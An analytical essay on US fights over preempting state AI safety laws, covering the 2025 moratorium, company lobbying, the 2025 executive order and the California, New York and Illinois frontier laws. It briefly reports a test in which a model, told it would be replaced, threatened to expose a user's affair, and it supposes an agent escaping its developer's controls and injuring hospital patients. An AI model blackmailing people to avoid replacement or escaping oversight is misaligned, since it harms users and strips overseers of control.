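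China's generative AI rules are mainly about political control, and testing whether a chatbot will criticise the Communist Party does little to prevent a biological attack. But complying takes time and money, and officials can delay a product's release, which neither SB 53 nor RAISE allows. Lehane described a contest in which American companies would carry a burden that Chinese companies escaped. That is wrong about the Chinese market but closer to the truth about exports, because the rules exempt research and services not offered to the public in mainland China.

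### What explains the American lead

In March 2025 Lehane wrote that the American lead is "not wide and is narrowing", citing DeepSeek's R1 as evidence. No state frontier safety law was in force before 2026, so state safety rules cannot explain why the lead had narrowed.

Chips explain much more. Since October 2022 the federal government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not a lack of money. Lehane evidently agreed that chips mattered, since he wanted export controls to protect the American lead. The government has both tightened and loosened its controls since then. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, which is more powerful than the chips China could buy before.

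Chinese companies also catch up by learning from American models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using its models' outputs for training. State safety laws do not make this easier.

Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) and found that China's best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), found a wider gap in cybersecurity, which matters more to national security than most benchmarks do. Neither figure includes models that American companies have built but not released, so the full gap may be larger.

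China was ahead in open-weight models. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind the closed models and three months behind China's Kimi. Stoica had expected China to take the lead if SB 1047 became law, but it did so even though the bill was vetoed.

### Costs, delay and liability

A small US lead over China makes the China argument more plausible in one respect, because even a short delay could use up much of that lead. The cost of compliance staff is a less convincing worry. If a developer hired 50 people at $400,000 each to comply with a state's law, it would spend $20 million a year. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years, or an average of $125 billion a year. The compliance staff would cost less than 0.02 per cent of that annual average.

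For a developer that only just exceeds SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, the same staff would cost 4 per cent of revenue. If ten states each required separate work on that scale, the cost would be 40 per cent of revenue. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer, similarly warned in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) that companies could face 50 different safety standards, reporting requirements and agencies. He also valued the whole AI governance industry at $227 million, which suggests that companies were still spending little on compliance compared with computing.

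Delay could do more damage. Suppose state rules hold up every major American model by a week, and a company releases three a year. If its engineers can work on the next model while they wait, each model reaches customers a week late, and a 13-week lead shrinks to 12. The delays add up only if they also hold back work on the next model. The company would then lose three weeks in the first year and six by the end of the second, almost half its lead.

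That could happen if a law stopped a company from using a new model internally, because developers increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. SB 1047 would have restricted internal use, but only while the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company whose model posed such a risk would have had a good reason to wait. Some of the delay would also affect Chinese developers, because they can't learn from an American model's outputs until they have access to it.

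Uncertainty about liability could make a company cautious even without a formal delay. The Rhode Island bill that Inside Privacy described would have imposed strict liability for injuries to people who were not using the model. An injured person would have had to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A developer could follow the industry's best safety practice and still owe damages it could not predict. Because the developer offers the same model nationwide, one small state's liability rule could affect its decisions everywhere, unless it blocked users in that state.

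Lehane could fairly object to a law like the Rhode Island bill, and he did mention uncertainty from state liability rules. But that bill had not become law by October 2025, and the two frontier bills that legislatures passed that year relied mostly on safety frameworks and incident reports. Ball, of Hyperdimensional, saw minimal risk in them for startups. He worried more that future legislatures could easily tighten them because the basic duties would already be in place. That is a reasonable concern about any law, but it is a better reason to oppose the later amendments than to forbid states from passing the first version.

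Frontier safety laws mostly don't cover small firms, so OpenAI's case for protecting such firms, though strong in general and well put, has little to do with those laws. A startup is more likely to struggle with state rules on hiring software, health advice or chatbots. The preemption Lehane described in March would have left all of those rules in force.

### Whether preemption would protect the lead

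Even if every state safety rule slowed American developers a little, overriding those rules would protect the American lead over China only if the federal government did not slow developers too. In June 2026 the federal government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-U.S. citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. Such an order can cut a company off from most of the world's customers, and no state frontier law has done anything comparable. The government acted because it thought the models' abilities were dangerous in the wrong hands, which is also why states wrote their laws.

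State safety rules can also help the United States keep its lead over China. If Chinese spies steal a model's weights, China gets the results of the training without paying for it, and the United States loses months of its advantage at once. SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against such theft, and CSIS found security measures, such as protection for model weights, in nearly all the state and international frameworks it compared. A company has its own reasons to guard its weights, but it risks only its own business, and a theft would also shrink the country's lead. A state law that made OpenAI spend more on guarding its weights would raise the company's costs, as Lehane feared, but it would also make it harder for China to catch up.

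## The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and Anthropic's opposition

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for preemption of state rules on frontier model security. Two months later House Republicans proposed a much broader ten-year moratorium on enforcing nearly all state AI laws. They put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill, a budget bill that the House passed on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, as IAPP reported. Several large AI companies lobbied for the moratorium. Anthropic opposed it, although it too wanted federal rules to replace state ones eventually.

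### The text the House passed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* barred states and cities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still pass such laws but could not enforce them until 2035. The bill defined an automated decision system as any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. Many credit scores would fit that definition.

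The bill exempted laws whose main purpose was to help people build or use AI, for example by speeding up permits. It also mentioned generally applicable laws, which treat AI like any other product that does the same job. But it listed equal treatment as one of several conditions joined by "and", so on a literal reading a general consumer-protection law was exempt only if its main purpose was also to promote AI. A state could have argued that the ban never applied to general laws because they don't regulate AI, but the courts would have had to settle the question. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, later added wording to protect such laws.

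The other exception, for laws with criminal penalties, would have given states a reason to write harsher laws. California's SB 53, then still a bill, relied on civil fines, so the state could not have enforced it under the moratorium. If the legislature had instead made it a crime to publish a false safety framework, the state could have prosecuted. Anthropic had earlier asked Wiener to remove criminal penalties from SB 1047.

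In California alone, the ban would have stopped the state from enforcing more than 20 laws and threatened another 30 bills, according to The Markup (2025). Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, drew up a longer list as part of her campaign against the measure. Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, included:

- Colorado's law against discrimination by high-risk AI systems
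- bans on rent-setting algorithms in Colorado and several cities
- the right to opt out of automated profiling, which 17 states had granted
- civil suits over sexual deepfakes
- Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects singers from imitations of their voices

None of the laws she named dealt with catastrophic risk. The year before, OpenAI's Kwon had told Wiener that it was proper for states to legislate on deepfakes and bias in hiring. The House ban would have left states with only criminal laws on those subjects, so the federal-jurisdiction argument could justify only a small part of the ban.

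The bill did not replace the state rules with federal ones. The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computer systems with commercial AI but imposed no duties on the companies that build AI.

This omission raised a constitutional doubt. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on states legalising sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. The moratorium also gave orders to the states. Its defenders could cite a 1978 law that bars states from regulating air fares, which the Court in *Murphy* interpreted as giving airlines a right to set their own prices. A court might have found a similar right for AI developers. But federal agencies still regulated airlines, especially on safety, and the budget bill included no comparable federal regulation of AI.

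At a Senate hearing on 8 May, Cruz cited a different precedent, a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes that Congress passed in 1998. He praised it for keeping states from stifling online commerce, according to a Tech Policy Press transcript. The original moratorium actually lasted three years, though Congress kept renewing it and made it permanent in 2016. It was also much narrower than the proposed AI moratorium, because it banned taxes on internet access and taxes that singled out online sales but left states free to police fraud and pass privacy laws.

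### Broadband money and the failed compromise

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority without the 60 votes normally needed to end debate. The Byrd Rule requires everything in such a bill to be mainly about the budget, and a flat ban on state laws isn't. Cruz therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband funding. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy.

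The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme. Cruz first proposed to bar states that regulated AI from the whole $42 billion programme, and then only from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. His committee insisted that the pause was now voluntary, because a state could keep enforcing its laws if it took none of the new money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*. An opposing analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee website argued that every state would have to certify compliance before it could commit any more broadband money, including money it had already received. Utah, which had AI laws, had $317 million at stake.

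The measure would have done little about the patchwork if Cruz's reading was correct. An equal split of $500 million would have given each state $10 million, which California could easily have turned down to keep its AI laws. If the opponents' reading was correct, the measure would probably have worked, because few states would give up hundreds of millions of dollars in rural internet funding.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect the ELVIS Act and children's safety laws, negotiated a compromise with Cruz on the last weekend of June. The compromise cut the pause to five years and exempted general laws on subjects such as child safety and a person's voice or likeness, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A law like SB 53, written specifically for frontier developers, would still have been unenforceable.

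The exemption satisfied few opponents. Cantwell objected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that social media companies would call any effort to protect children an undue burden. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that the wording could lead to endless lawsuits and a new kind of patchwork. Judges in different states could have disagreed about which burdens were undue, seriously undermining the uniformity the measure was meant to create.

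Blackburn withdrew from the deal within a day. She told the Senate, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," and said the states had passed the laws Congress had not. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, opposed.

This vote exaggerates the strength of the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove the measure once he had lost. But the opposition was still broad. Inside Privacy counted 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states against the broadband version. Republicans could lose only three of their own senators on the budget bill, which then passed 51 to 50, so a few objectors had a great deal of power.

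TechNet, the trade group Anthropic had joined, said a pause would help Congress and the industry work out a national framework. The argument has some force, because once fifty states have their own laws, officials and interest groups in each state will be ready to defend them. But a pause would also have removed the companies' main reason to want a federal law. Carmakers asked Congress for a national emissions standard only when several states were about to write their own. With no state rules for ten years, AI companies could have blocked any federal bill they disliked and remained unregulated.

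### Where the companies stood

Microsoft was the most open of the four large companies in supporting the moratorium. Fred Humphries, its head of US government affairs, argued against "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security" in Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). The article described the moratorium as a top priority for Meta too, but quoted nobody from Meta. It found that most companies had left the lobbying to trade groups such as the Chamber of Commerce.

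One of those groups was INCOMPAS, whose members include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, the Financial Times reported in June that INCOMPAS's chief executive, the former congressman Chip Pickering, was lobbying for the ban on the four companies' behalf. Pickering called the moratorium the right policy for American leadership and "equally important in the race against China". AppleInsider noted that none of the four companies would comment.

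Google had publicly asked for preemption in March, but only for frontier models. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reported that both Google and OpenAI had pushed for the moratorium because they thought a jumble of state laws would create uncertainty and stifle innovation.

OpenAI's public statements were vaguer. Sam Altman, who had recommended government licensing in 2023, said at the hearing on 8 May 2025 that requiring approval in advance would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, described the senators as mostly friendly and the hearing as devoted to beating China. When a senator asked about a ten-year "learning period" for the states, Altman said he wasn't sure what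 that meant, but that a single light-touch federal approach sounded great to him. He clearly supported preemption, but he did not endorse ten years without any federal rule, and the House committee did not publish the text of its moratorium until three days later.

Lobbying records are limited evidence because companies disclose what they lobbied on and how much they spent, but not which side they took. From April to June 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying, Google $3.2 million and OpenAI's for-profit company $620,000, according to Axios (2025). Meta's spending had fallen from $8 million in the previous quarter, before the moratorium was proposed. Its filing covered issues ranging from misinformation to digital trade, so these figures don't show how much it spent on the moratorium.

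Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying, two and a half times as much as in the previous quarter and more than OpenAI. Its filing listed the AI provisions of the budget bill, and the public record clearly shows that it opposed the moratorium.

### Amodei's essay

On 5 June, while the Senate was considering the bill, The New York Times published an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He wrote that it was understandable that people wanted to prevent inconsistent state laws that might be burdensome or weaken America against China. But he called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*.

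His first objection was to the moratorium's length. He thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". Supporters could answer that state laws also become obsolete quickly when technology moves fast, and that Congress could end the moratorium at any time. But that would have required a new law, and Congress is slow. If Congress did nothing, the moratorium would leave the country with no rules, whereas without it the states could keep updating theirs.

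He also objected that there was no federal plan. Without one, he wrote, the country would get "the worst of both worlds", with states unable to act and no national policy. This objection would have applied equally to the five-year compromise, since it didn't depend on the moratorium's length.

In place of the moratorium, Amodei wanted the White House and Congress to create a national transparency standard. Developers would have to adopt and publish policies for testing their models and explain how they planned to reduce the risks they found. They would also have to disclose what they had done to make a model safe before releasing it. Anthropic already published such information voluntarily. As an example, he described a test in which its newest model, told that it would soon be replaced, threatened to reveal a user's affair unless the user cancelled the plan. Another company could find the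 same behavior in its own model and keep quiet. Amodei argued that mandatory disclosure would show Congress whether it needed to do more.

Amodei thought states could pass narrow transparency laws that were not "overly prescriptive or burdensome" until there was a federal standard, which could then supersede them. He therefore accepted preemption in principle, and had taken much the same position in his letter to Newsom on SB 1047. He and Altman both wanted one national rule and differed mainly on what should happen before Congress wrote it.

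In one respect he was asking for less than in 2024, when he had told Newsom that publishing safety frameworks would not be enough and had suggested stronger incentives such as liability. In the essay he asked only for transparency and left anything further for Congress to decide later.

It therefore matters how much state law the federal standard would replace. If Congress required developers to publish their safety frameworks and overrode only state laws on publishing them, a state could still require developers to take reasonable care. If Congress instead overrode every state law on catastrophic risk, no state could act against a developer that published a weak framework and followed it, and the public would again have to wait for Congress. Amodei's objection to the moratorium would then apply, in a milder form, to his own proposal.

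### The charge of regulatory capture

Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* replied that an established company asking for regulation deserves suspicion, and that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got his way. The general point is sound, since a fixed cost hurts a small company more than a large one. However, the more detailed proposal Anthropic published in July applied only to the largest developers. It suggested thresholds of $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research and development spending, which would have exempted any startup below both.

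David Sacks, the venture capitalist then serving as Trump's adviser on AI, made a stronger accusation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, had published an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, describing himself as both hopeful about AI and deeply afraid of it. On 14 October Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. Regulatory capture usually means that an agency has come to serve the industry it regulates, but Sacks meant that a company was promoting regulation to hurt its competitors.

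Clark called the attack perplexing and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. He replied to Sacks that working with startups had changed the company's thinking about regulation and convinced it that a federal standard was important.

Amodei responded in a statement on 21 October that Anthropic had long preferred a national standard to a patchwork of state laws and had supported SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and he said harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

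Sacks was wrong about who had caused the frenzy. Few of that year's state AI bills concerned frontier safety, where Anthropic had been most active. Wiener had written SB 1047 without Anthropic's support, and the company had then pressed him to weaken it. The claim about startups doesn't fit SB 53 either, given the exemption.

A more plausible suspicion is that Anthropic wanted to burden its large competitors, or companies that release open-weight models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the second accusation in November, after Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a largely automated cyberattack. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that when a senator expressed alarm, LeCun told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture" and who hoped to regulate open models out of existence. But the hackers had used Claude, a closed model, so the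 incident did little to make closed models look safer. The transparency standard Amodei had proposed would not have banned open release, and Meta had built its own AI strategy around releasing open models.

Sacks also had financial interests. He had sold some of his best-known holdings, but he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Whether a particular state law is good does not depend on his investments or Anthropic's revenue. Both are reasons to check the details, which favoured Anthropic in the case of SB 53.

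Like its opponents, Anthropic has since put money into politics, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation and opposes the super PACs backed by OpenAI's investors. Amodei denied that Anthropic's safety work was theatre, but admitted that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and sometimes struggled to balance safety with profit.

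### The defence bill

By August 2025, after the Senate vote, OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). In September, Cruz released a legislative framework that revived the idea, along with a bill to let AI companies request the suspension of federal rules that hindered them, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank.

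The Carnegie Endowment had predicted in July that a second attempt would need either another budget bill or a bipartisan compromise that included some federal rules. In November, House Republican leaders instead considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes, according to the Center for American Progress. Trump publicly called for one federal standard. But the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats, and some Republicans still objected. In early December, the House leaders gave up on using the defence bill and said they would look for another way to pass preemption.

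### What the executive order could do

On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws would lose part of their broadband money. The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). State frontier safety laws do not clearly fall into any of those groups.

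A president can direct federal officials but has no authority to tell states which of their laws to enforce, so each part of the order depended on some other legal power.

A lawsuit doesn't stop a state law from applying unless a judge blocks the law. The Justice Department also needs a legal ground, and Bullock thought the commerce clause was a weak basis for challenging frontier safety laws. Free speech may be a stronger one. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they dealt with hate speech and misinformation, because the state was probably forcing them to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could make the same argument against having to publish a safety framework. But a description of how a company tests for biological weapons risks is more factual than an opinion about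 what counts as hate speech, and courts give states more freedom to require factual disclosures.

The threat to withhold money has a different weakness, which is that Congress controls federal spending. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court allowed Congress to attach clearly stated conditions to grants if they relate to the purpose of the money. Congress created the broadband programme in 2021 without mentioning AI laws, and the Senate had just voted to remove a condition of this kind. The government's best reply is that the order covers only money left over after states have paid for their networks, and that the Commerce Department has some discretion over how states use it.

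The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the commission voted 2 to 0 in July 2026 to seek comments on a draft statement under which a law like Colorado's would be preempted to the extent it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC told the commission it has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind the courts, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court refused to defer to a similar declaration by the Food and Drug Administration. The commission's theory is aimed at laws against bias, which the administration believes force models to give untrue answers, but a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't force a developer to deceive anyone.

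By late November 2026 no court had ruled on the task force's arguments or the FTC's theory. The closest thing to a test was a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination. Broadband Breakfast reported that the Justice Department had also sued, but the Associated Press, in the June article carried by ABC News, had found no indication that the administration had gone to court against any state's AI law.

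Colorado replaced its law before a judge could rule on it. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a new version that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said this version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have made the legislature act sooner, but Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law two years earlier, and the state had already postponed it.

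The order did not deter other states. The Associated Press reported that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and the sponsor of a frontier safety bill in Illinois dismissed the order, saying "we're pretty independent". The order also did not give the companies the single national standard they had asked for. SB 53 took effect in California three weeks after Trump signed the order, and every large frontier developer doing business there had to comply.

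## California, New York and Illinois laws as a test of the patchwork argument

When OpenAI, Meta and Google began complaining about a patchwork of state rules, no state had a law on frontier AI safety. California enacted one in September 2025, New York in December and Illinois in July 2026. Readers can now compare the three laws to see whether a developer can obey them all and how much extra work the differences cause.

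### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener designed SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, described it as a blueprint for other states.

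The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

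A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model might be dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The developer chooses the tests and thresholds itself. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a regular summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

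SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model, its duty of reasonable care and its annual audits. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

Anthropic had asked for many of these terms a year earlier, in SB 1047. SB 53 largely meets four requests that Wiener had refused or only partly accepted in that bill: 15 days to report an incident, whistleblower rules that exclude contractors, an exemption for authorised military and intelligence operations, and no open-ended category of "other grave harms".

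Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, while it was still before the legislature. The company wrote that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted. It thus accepted the patchwork argument as a reason to want a federal law, but not to oppose a state one. It also argued that competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety disclosures, and that a legal duty would prevent this. Anthropic was already doing most of what the law required, but the law made those practices mandatory.

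OpenAI did not endorse the bill and asked Newsom for deemed compliance instead. After he signed it, Meta called the law a positive step. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill.

California's legislature accepted a version of the patchwork argument within the state. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

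### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul thought it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it on 19 December on the condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

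The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of its text with language from California's law. The final version also drops the original bill's threshold of $100 million in computing costs for a single model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York also dropped a planned requirement for outside audits after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

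New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days. It also set up an office within its Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, to administer the law, and gave the department broad power to write further rules.

Before signing the RAISE Act, Hochul agreed with the legislature to bring it closer to California's law. She said it built on that law, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the act while also calling for federal legislation, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the Trump administration defended its March 2026 plan for preemption by warning of "woke" laws in Democratic states, such as the RAISE Act. The label is an odd fit for the act, which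 deals with weapons and cyberattacks.

### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois House had passed it unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that legislators modelled it on the California and New York laws, and that industry lobbyists had urged them to aim for a "de facto" national standard.

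But the industry was divided. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights described a fierce lobbying campaign against the bill, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI had endorsed the three laws' shared approach as the basis for a national standard. Google's and Meta's positions on the New York and Illinois laws are less clear.

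Illinois added the audits that New York had dropped. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that they be read on its premises to protect trade secrets or national security. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the developer has a framework that covers the required subjects and whether the developer follows it, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

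The duty to publish a framework also starts in 2028. But from January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the state and paid a fee.

The table compares the main terms of the three laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
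| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, with an academic exemption | Same thresholds |
| Safety framework | Published, followed and reviewed every year | Same as California | Nearly the same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
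| Outside audits | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Federal rules can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, framework and audits |

Some people who usually distrust regulation have accepted this model. John Bailey compared the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, and concluded that compulsory transparency was "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

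### One incident under three laws

State laws can duplicate each other, so that a company has to do the same thing several times. They can diverge, so that one state requires more than another but a company can still obey both. They can also contradict each other, so that obeying one means breaking another. The patchwork argument is strongest when laws contradict each other, because no amount of extra effort lets a company obey both.

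Suppose a developer covered by all three laws is testing a new AI agent on its own servers. The agent gets past the company's controls, reaches a hospital's network and shuts down equipment, injuring two patients. The company works out what happened at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. California and Illinois both define a "critical safety incident" to include a loss of control that causes bodily injury, and New York would presumably treat such an incident the same way.

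If the agent is still active and patients are in imminent danger, the company has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to warn an appropriate authority. California and Illinois use the same wording for this duty, and both accept a law-enforcement or public-safety agency with jurisdiction, so one call to the right agency could satisfy both.

By 9 a.m. on Thursday, the company must report to New York's Department of Financial Services, the Illinois emergency management agency and the Illinois Attorney General. Illinois requires the date, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident, and a short plain-language description. California gives the company until 16 March to report the same things to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and also whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

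A company that sends one short report to all four offices on Wednesday should meet every deadline, and it can amend the report in California and Illinois if it learns more later. Meeting the strictest deadline also meets the others, but each state still needs its own copy, so reporting only to Illinois wouldn't satisfy California.

Most of the work in this example is duplication, and the difference between 72 hours and 15 days is a divergence. Neither the example nor the main terms in the table contain a contradiction. The California law and the Illinois Senate text also make one less likely, because they let developers redact published documents to comply with any other federal or state law. If one state required a company to publish something that another required it to keep secret, the company could leave it out.

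States could reduce the duplication by sharing confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, as Narayan (2026) proposed in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. This would save a developer work only if each state agreed to accept a report that arrived that way.

Agencies may also apply the same wording differently. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, notes that California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. New York and Illinois will face similar questions and may reach different answers.

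LaRoche (2026) observed in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence to keep. If one state later required companies to keep a model's activity logs for two years and another for five, a developer could comply with both by keeping them for five. The requirements would conflict only if a third state required the developer to delete the logs before five years had passed.

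### How much deemed compliance California granted

In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to accept the EU's code of practice or a CAISI agreement in place of the state's own requirements. SB 53 included only a small part of what it requested. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), the law lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rule.

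The developer still has to publish its framework and transparency reports. It can't rely on the EU code, which isn't a federal rule, or on a voluntary CAISI testing agreement, which isn't a law, regulation or guidance document. If it breaks the federal rule it chooses, it also breaks California law.

New York, like California, lets a federal rule replace only its incident-reporting duty. Illinois lets a federal rule replace the framework and audit duties too, but under the Senate text that rule must cover incident reports, catastrophic risk and independent audits together. A federal law on incident reporting alone could therefore replace the reporting duties in California and New York but would change nothing in Illinois.

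These provisions will do little until the federal government writes a suitable rule, but they may help the states in court. Morrison Foerster noted that they make judges less likely to read a future federal law as implicitly displacing the state laws.

### What the differences cost

In September 2025, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state proposals, including those in California and New York, imposed costs far beyond their borders that "far outweigh local benefits". They wrote this before California passed SB 53 and New York softened the RAISE Act, so their criticism applies less well to the enacted laws.

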